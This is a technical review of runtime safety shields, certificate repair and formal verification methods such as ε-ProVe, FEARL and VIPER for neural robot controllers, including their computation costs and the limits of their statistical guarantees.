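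Filters with these computation times do not guarantee complete safety. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both. In simulation, however, only 68.9% of runs with the filter and full arm movement were free of collisions, compared with 17.1% without the filter. They attribute the remaining collisions to perception errors and contact with unprotected parts of the arm. Agarwal's filter reduced collisions with moving obstacles from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. If no command satisfies its constraints, it sends the policy's original command, so it has no verified backup. Park and colleagues stop the robot in that situation, but they describe their constraint as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

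### Simulating the backup

Model predictive shielding recomputes the backup controller's trajectory at each control step. If it looks up to N steps ahead, it may have to compute N backup commands and N predictions before the next control step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore treats the choice of N as a trade-off between computing time and unnecessary rejections.

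The policy's size usually doesn't affect how much computation the shield needs, because the shield simulates only the backup. But *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a more general version that follows the policy for a chosen time before switching to the backup. If it follows a policy with 7 million parameters for ten steps, the simulation needs about 140 million operations for the policy alone. The computation then grows with the policy's size, so the shield loses one of its main advantages.

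Memory can also be a problem if the model of the physical system is a large network. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) used a network with 19 million parameters to predict what the robot's camera would see. The weights take only 76 megabytes in single precision, but a 48-gigabyte GPU could not evaluate 50 or more candidate commands, presumably because the intermediate values for all those predictions filled the rest of its memory.

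Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, timed the planner-based shield of Banerjee and colleagues. On a benchmark called B1, they added obstacles one at a time and ran the system 200 times with each number of obstacles:

| Obstacles | Interventions | Time for all checks and interventions |
|---|---|---|
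| 1 | 622 | 269.8 s |
| 2 | 972 | 413.6 s |
| 3 | 1,354 | 573.2 s |

These three results lie almost on a straight line, with about 0.41 seconds for each intervention and 12 seconds for everything else. If that breakdown is right, the routine checks took about 0.06 seconds per run, and the planner's search for replacements took nearly all the time.

The four kinds of check compare as follows:

| Check | Work at each step | Measured time |
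|---|---|---|
| Formula | fixed number of operations | under 0.5 ms, plus 42 ms to process images |
| Table | lookup and comparison | 0.35–0.46 ms, with simulator |
| Optimisation | search for the closest allowed command | 0.36–11.4 ms, without perception |
| Simulation | up to N predictions | roughly 60 ms per run, plus 0.41 s per intervention |

### Repairing the certificate instead

A shield has to handle an obstacle every time the system meets it. If the obstacle is permanent, proving the system safe again may take less computation. The method of Lv and colleagues starts with a policy and a neural barrier certificate that were valid before the obstacle appeared. It draws a box around the obstacle, with some margin, and changes the certificate only inside the box.

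Even there, it keeps all but the last layer of the certificate network. The new certificate is then a weighted sum:

B(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

The functions φ come from the earlier layers and stay fixed, so the barrier conditions at any state x are linear in the weights w. Linear programming can therefore find suitable weights quickly.

The conditions must hold at every state in the box, but the program can check only a finite number. It therefore checks the points of a grid over the box and requires each condition to hold there with a margin. If the quantity in a condition changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, a margin of 0.2 is enough to guarantee the condition at the states in between.

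If no weights work, the program also adjusts the policy inside the box. If that fails, it retrains both the policy and the certificate there. Finally, it computes where the system can enter and leave the box and checks that the old and new certificates fit together at those crossings.

On B1, the repair for the first obstacle took 67.9 seconds because the policy had to change too. The repairs for the next two took 13.5 and 14.3 seconds, bringing the total to 95.7 seconds. The shield took 573.2 seconds over 200 runs with all three obstacles.

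The 95.7 seconds cover three repairs, including the final checks, but not the 616.6 seconds it took to build the original certificate. The 573.2 seconds cover every check and intervention by the shield in all 200 runs. Neither total includes the time to detect the obstacles. The shield takes about 2.9 seconds per run, so its total time exceeds the repair time after about 34 runs, or about 250 if we count the original certificate. On another benchmark, B2, which has two obstacles, the repairs took 104.5 seconds and the shield took 116.2, so the two times are equal at about 180 runs.

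The shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times across the B1 and B2 configurations. On the other two benchmarks, a pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill, the count reached 5,789. The repaired systems succeeded in every run, while the shield succeeded in 97% of runs on B1 with three obstacles and 99% on B2. But this shield uses a slow planner. A shield with a linear backup would need far less time per intervention, which might change the comparison.

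Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited than repair to obstacles that soon disappear, and they do not claim that repair is better in general. The first repair for the pendulum took 932 seconds, over 15 minutes. Until it finished, the system had no valid certificate for its new surroundings and would have to stop or use a shield.

Unlike shielding, repair also depends on how sharply the policy's command can change between grid points, because the margin must allow for that change. If a larger policy doubles the margin needed, the grid has to be twice as fine to compensate, which means four times as many points for two state variables and 64 times as many for six.

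### The cost of an intervention

An intervention can move the robot into a state that was rare in the policy's training. Hu and colleagues found that after their filter lifted the arm unusually high to avoid an obstacle, the policy sometimes behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. On the longest tasks, with full arm movement, the filter reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Across all tasks, the success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot knocked over fewer things that would later get in its way.

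A similar trade-off can occur with moving obstacles. In one test by Agarwal, the share of completed tasks fell from 65.4% to 58.5% with the filter, but the share completed without a collision rose from 39.6% to 49.0%.

Delay is a more serious problem because it can affect safety. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* also tested a mode that samples 100 safe commands and picks the one closest to the policy's own command. This raised the time per step from 43 to about 220 milliseconds. The simulator paused during this computation, but a real arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 11 centimetres in 220 milliseconds.

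Averages can hide such delays. Aegis intervened about once every 16,000 steps. If each intervention took 0.41 seconds, as the planner's did on B1, it would add only 0.03 milliseconds to the average step, but the arm would still have to wait 0.41 seconds for a command when it was in danger.

The system can avoid the wait by preparing a replacement in advance. A linear backup can compute its command at every control step in a few operations. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) keeps the last plan that passed its check, including a route to a safe stop, and returns to it if the new plan fails. A stored plan of 50 commands with six numbers each takes 2.4 kilobytes in double precision. The plan depends on the accuracy of the predictions used to make it, so it needs enough margin to remain safe if the robot has drifted off course.

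## Can a very large policy be built so that only a small part needs a proof?

Nobody can verify a whole robot policy with billions of parameters, but the part that chooses the command can be very small. If every command comes from a small network that also reads the safety sensors, engineers may only have to verify that network. FEARL, a method from June 2026, applies this idea to policies that contain large pretrained models. It builds on verification-guided shielding, an earlier technique that verifies a policy region by region and runs a shield only where the proof fails.

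### Running the shield only where the proof fails

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained more than 250 policies for Particle World, a simple navigation task, and examined the five best. None collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found inputs for each that led to an unsafe command. A shield prevented collisions, but it used 1,000 logical formulas. Running it before every command made a run take 31 to 40 times as long, even though it replaced only 5 to 11% of the commands.

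The team therefore sorted the policy's possible inputs before deployment:

1. ε-ProVe, a sampling program, divides the input space into boxes and labels each one as probably safe or not.
2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks every box in the first group and relabels any that contains a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges the remaining boxes, about 60,000 of them in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones, so that the system can quickly look up whether the current input lies in one.

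At runtime, the shield checks commands only when the input falls inside a merged box. Merging may include some inputs that have a valid proof, which causes unnecessary checks but does not reduce safety.

In Particle World, the shield was then active for 29 to 45% of the steps, and runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. In a second task, where a robot finds its way using only local sensors, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. The exact check took about two hours per policy in Particle World. The team skipped it for the second task, so those results depend on sampling alone.

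### How ε-ProVe enumerates safe regions

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe because finding all the safe inputs exactly is even harder than searching for one counterexample. The program runs the network on n random points in a box of inputs. It accepts the box if every output is safe and rejects it if every output is unsafe. If the outputs are mixed, it halves the box along one input and tests each half, repeating this until the boxes reach a minimum size.

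Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and is safe up to 0.7. The full range gives both safe and unsafe outputs, so ε-ProVe cuts it at 0.5 and accepts the lower half. It then cuts the upper half at 0.75, rejects everything above that, and cuts the rest at 0.625. It accepts the piece from 0.5 to 0.625. If it stops there, it has certified 62.5% of the range, although 70% is safe.

The samples could miss an unsafe part of a box. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, if more than a fraction ρ of the box is unsafe, the probability that all n samples are safe is below

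(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 0.5% and n = 3,500, the probability is about 0.000000024. Over 10,000 boxes, the chance of making this mistake at least once is about 0.02%. ε-ProVe can guarantee, with high confidence, that at most 0.5% of any accepted box is unsafe. It does not guarantee that the whole box is safe, because all 3,500 samples would miss an unsafe strip filling 0.01% of the box about 70% of the time.

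In return, ε-ProVe is fast. For a small network with two inputs, it certified 78.5% of the domain in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took 234 minutes to find that 79.1% was safe. For one property of an ACAS Xu network, it found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds.

ε-ProVe only has to run the network, so extra parameters slow it down far less than extra inputs. Cutting the range of each value in a 224 × 224 colour image just once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes. For this method, a large policy needs a part with few inputs even more than it needs a part with few neurons.

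### FEARL's safety module

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split the policy into two networks, a controller and a safety module. The controller, which can be any size, takes the camera image and the task description and outputs a context vector, a list of 12 to 128 numbers. A final function keeps each number between −1 and 1. The safety module has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It takes the context vector and a few safety sensor readings, such as laser distance measurements, and chooses the robot's action.

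One version uses SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, as the controller. Its pretrained part has about 256 million parameters. The safety module has only about 2,000, because it just receives 16 context numbers and 11 distances and chooses among three actions.

Each safety rule forbids certain actions when the sensor readings lie in a given region, and the safety module must obey it for every possible context vector. Imagine a module that reads the distance d to an obstacle ahead, in metres, and a single context number z. It drives forward whenever F is positive:

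F = d − 0.5 + 0.2z

The rule forbids driving forward when d is 0.2 or less. In that case F is at most 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the module satisfies the rule for every value of z. The proof holds however many parameters the controller has, even if it completely misinterprets the instruction. Engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof, as long as they leave the safety module unchanged.

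The drawback of this independence is that the safety module has to be safe even for context vectors that may never occur. For example, if the formula contained 0.4z instead of 0.2z, F could reach 0.1 and the proof would fail, even if the real controller never output a z near 1.

Corsi and colleagues trained FEARL policies for three simulated tasks: moving an agent around a square, driving a wheeled robot with a laser scanner to a goal indoors, and keeping a four-legged robot inside a 16-metre square. They used ε-ProVe to divide the module's inputs into certified and uncertified regions. At runtime, a shield checks the action only in the uncertified regions.

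| Task | Sensor and context inputs | Certified volume | Time | Violations without shield | Success without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 22.7 s | 0.0% | 100.0 / 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 1,521.6 s | 1.3% | 73.1 / 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 2,690.8 s | 2.7% | 80.1 / 68.2% | 1.13% |
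| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 3,271.2 s | 1.6% | 89.6 / 87.2% | 0.74% |

With the shield, no policy violated a rule. But 100 test episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three, so the argument for safety has to rest mainly on the certificate and the shield.

With SmolVLA, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. The SmolVLA policy needed nearly ten times as many replacements as the policy with the custom controller, even though its certified volume was larger. Certified volume measures how much of the input space the certificate covers, but the robot may spend much of its time outside that region.

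Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the shield can reduce reward. The limit is the product of the number of steps, the uncertified share of the volume, the maximum reward per episode, and a concentration factor of at least 1. The concentration factor measures how much more often the robot encounters its most common inputs than it would if its inputs were spread evenly. For the SmolVLA policy, 500 steps and an uncertified share of 8.8% give a limit of at least 44 times the maximum reward, which is too high to be useful for estimating the actual loss.

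They also tested a version of the indoor policy on a real robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs both with and without the shield. It collided in five of the 18 runs without the shield and in none with it. If the shield made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs would be about 2%. In one failed run, the position tracker gave a wrong reading and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the laser scanner does not depend on the tracker.

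### How much of the certified volume could be wrong?

For the simulated tasks, Corsi and colleagues aim for an error of at most 0.5% of the certified volume, with 99.99% confidence. Unlike the Particle World results, these certificates were not checked against an exact method. The confidence also falls as the number of boxes grows. By the formula above, 3,500 samples per box give 99.99% confidence for up to about 4,200 boxes. The settings allow 20 successive cuts, which could produce about a million boxes and lower the confidence to about 97.5%.

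The certificate for the real robot is weaker than stated. The reported error is 0.5% at 97.6% confidence, based on 100 samples per box. But 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61, so 100 safe samples give only 39% confidence that no more than 0.5% of a single box is unsafe. At 97.6% confidence, the same samples support an error of about 3.7%.

An error of 0.5% by volume can also affect far more than 0.5% of the controller's outputs. Suppose each of SmolVLA's 16 context numbers always stays within the same 70% of its range. The context vectors then fill only 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%, of the possible volume, so every one that the controller ever outputs could lie in the wrongly certified 0.5%. That would be an unlucky coincidence, but the certificate does not rule it out. The limit that Corsi and colleagues prove for the violation rate has the same weakness, because it multiplies the 0.5% by the concentration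 factor. If the robot's inputs fill only 0.3% of the volume, the factor is at least 300 and the limit is above 100%.

The rules apply to a small part of the volume. Indoors, each rule applies only when two or three neighbouring distances are below 0.2 metres, on a scale from 0 to 3. Only about 1% of all possible readings meet this condition, and any action counts as safe for the rest. If the certified volume is a share of the whole input space, as Corsi and colleagues define it, an error of 0.5% could cover 40% or more of the inputs to which the rules apply.

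An exact verifier could remove this uncertainty, and a module with 64 hidden neurons is small enough to make that realistic. For these tasks, it would be even simpler for the shield to check the rules at every step, which indoors means comparing 11 distances with 0.2 metres. This check would leave no sampling error and would also work for an ordinary policy without a safety module.

So FEARL's certificate is not really needed to enforce these rules. Corsi and colleagues want it mainly to know before deployment where the policy is already safe and where it depends on the shield. They also point out that a shield can be slow when it has to search a continuous range of actions under several constraints. Skipping the shield in certified regions could then save a lot of time.

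### Single actions and blind spots

The proof covers one action at a time and includes no model of how the robot moves, so it does not establish an invariant set. The indoor robot drives at most 6.3 centimetres per step, so a limit of 20 centimetres leaves it about three steps from an obstacle. That may well be enough for stationary obstacles, but the certificate does not prove that a robot obeying the rules will never collide.

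Sometimes the robot cannot obey the rules. When obstacles are close on one side, the rules forbid driving forward or turning toward that side. When obstacles are close on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no command for stopping or reversing. Kim and colleagues' test for a proper shield checks for this kind of conflict.

The rules also miss some hazards. As written, the rule against driving forward applies only if the three central laser beams all measure 20 centimetres or less. The beams are 18 degrees apart, so at that distance the three span about 12 centimetres. A chair leg directly ahead could block just one beam and not trigger the rule.

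Finally, the proof assumes that the sensors detect every hazard. The scanner on the real robot measures distances in a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a table top above that plane. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so it treats a surface the laser cannot detect as free space.

Corsi and colleagues reply that many common requirements, such as avoiding collisions and staying inside a workspace, need only simple sensors. They acknowledge that their method does not cover hazards that a robot can recognise only from rich inputs such as images, like a glass cup too close to the edge of a table, and they leave these to future work. This limit is hard to remove because the proof is designed to hold for any context vector. The controller could use that vector to signal the cup, but the proof would still have to cover vectors that leave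 the cup out.

### Proving a smaller copy safe

Another way to avoid verifying a large policy is distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate it. The proof then covers the copy.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to copy neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether an angle exceeds 5 degrees, and each path through the tests ends in a command. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, and finds the original network's command for each. It then trains a new tree on all the data collected so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong command would reduce the reward most.

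The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores in the video game Pong, in a simplified version of it, and in balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses the simplified game by showing that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. Their first attempt at the proof produced a counterexample, which they eliminated by making the paddle slightly longer. The safety proof for the cart and pole covers only ten steps of a linear approximation. These proofs apply to the trees, so the tree is the policy to deploy.

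A proof about the copy guarantees little if the original is deployed, even when the two are very similar. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) show this in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained policies for teams of drones on a 20 × 20 grid and distilled them into trees that chose the same action 97.9% of the time. Verifying the trees took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. For five drones, the trees had a verified collision probability of 0.3% per run, below the required 1%.

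To transfer this result to the original policy, suppose that the two disagree with probability ε at each step. Over H steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most H × ε, and without a disagreement they behave identically. Therefore:

collision probability of the original ≤ collision probability of the copy + H × ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. Lowering the limit to 1% would require the tree to disagree with the network on only about one decision in 29,000, instead of one in 48.

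They relied on simulation instead. In 10,000 runs, the original policy collided in 0.2% and the trees in 0.3%, and the other safety measures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is reassuring, but simulation could provide the same kind of evidence without a tree. The trees also depended on hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the raw observations alone, agreement was only 78.2%. For a policy that uses a camera, someone would first have to find a short list of quantities that captures what matters in the images.

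In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to imitate an image-based controller, but gave them the true state of the system instead of the image. They verified these networks in the control loop, then widened the computed sets of states to allow for the difference between the small networks and the original controller.

To estimate that difference, they chose 60 random starting states in each region and ran both controllers from each one. They recorded the largest distance between the two runs and used the 58th smallest of the 60 distances as the margin. The distance for a new random start is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 58/61, or about 95%.

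On three systems, this method verified 72 to 79% of the starting cells that were safe in simulation, taking about six hours per system. At least 97.9% of the cells it reported as safe were safe in simulation. The size of the image-based controller affects only the time for the test runs. But the guarantee applies to a random starting state, so about 5% of the starting states in a region could lie outside the margin. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a proof for every state. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of state variables, as in other methods that split the initial set. The cart and pole, which has four state variables, needed 625 regions.

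A copy can also serve as the backup controller in a shield, as the linear formulas of Zhu and colleagues do. The proof then does not depend on how closely the copy matches the original.

### What remains out of reach

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained models. They consider full verification of a general-purpose model "technically remote". For many open-ended tasks, it is hard even to state what a proof should establish. They recommend verifying the parts of a system that have a clear definition of correctness and using a Simplex design to limit what the large model can do.

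Zheng and colleagues propose that researchers begin with tasks for which a program can check the answer, such as verifying small guardrail networks. Researchers would then work out how to combine guarantees for separate parts, and next build complete control systems whose certificates are updated during operation. They would try to verify large models directly only after that, starting with models for narrow, well-specified domains. Zheng and colleagues call verifying unrestricted general-purpose models a grand challenge, but they do not make it a condition for using such models safely.

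A system made of verified parts can still fail if its software misrepresents the physical world, for example when the perception software misses a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues would like each part to pass on its uncertainty and assumptions along with its output, but no theory yet exists for combining these into a guarantee for the whole system. For FEARL, such a guarantee would have to combine a statistical certificate, a shield that enforces fixed rules, 18 runs on a real robot and the assumption that the scanner detects every obstacle. Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing such different kinds of evidence to a single confidence score.
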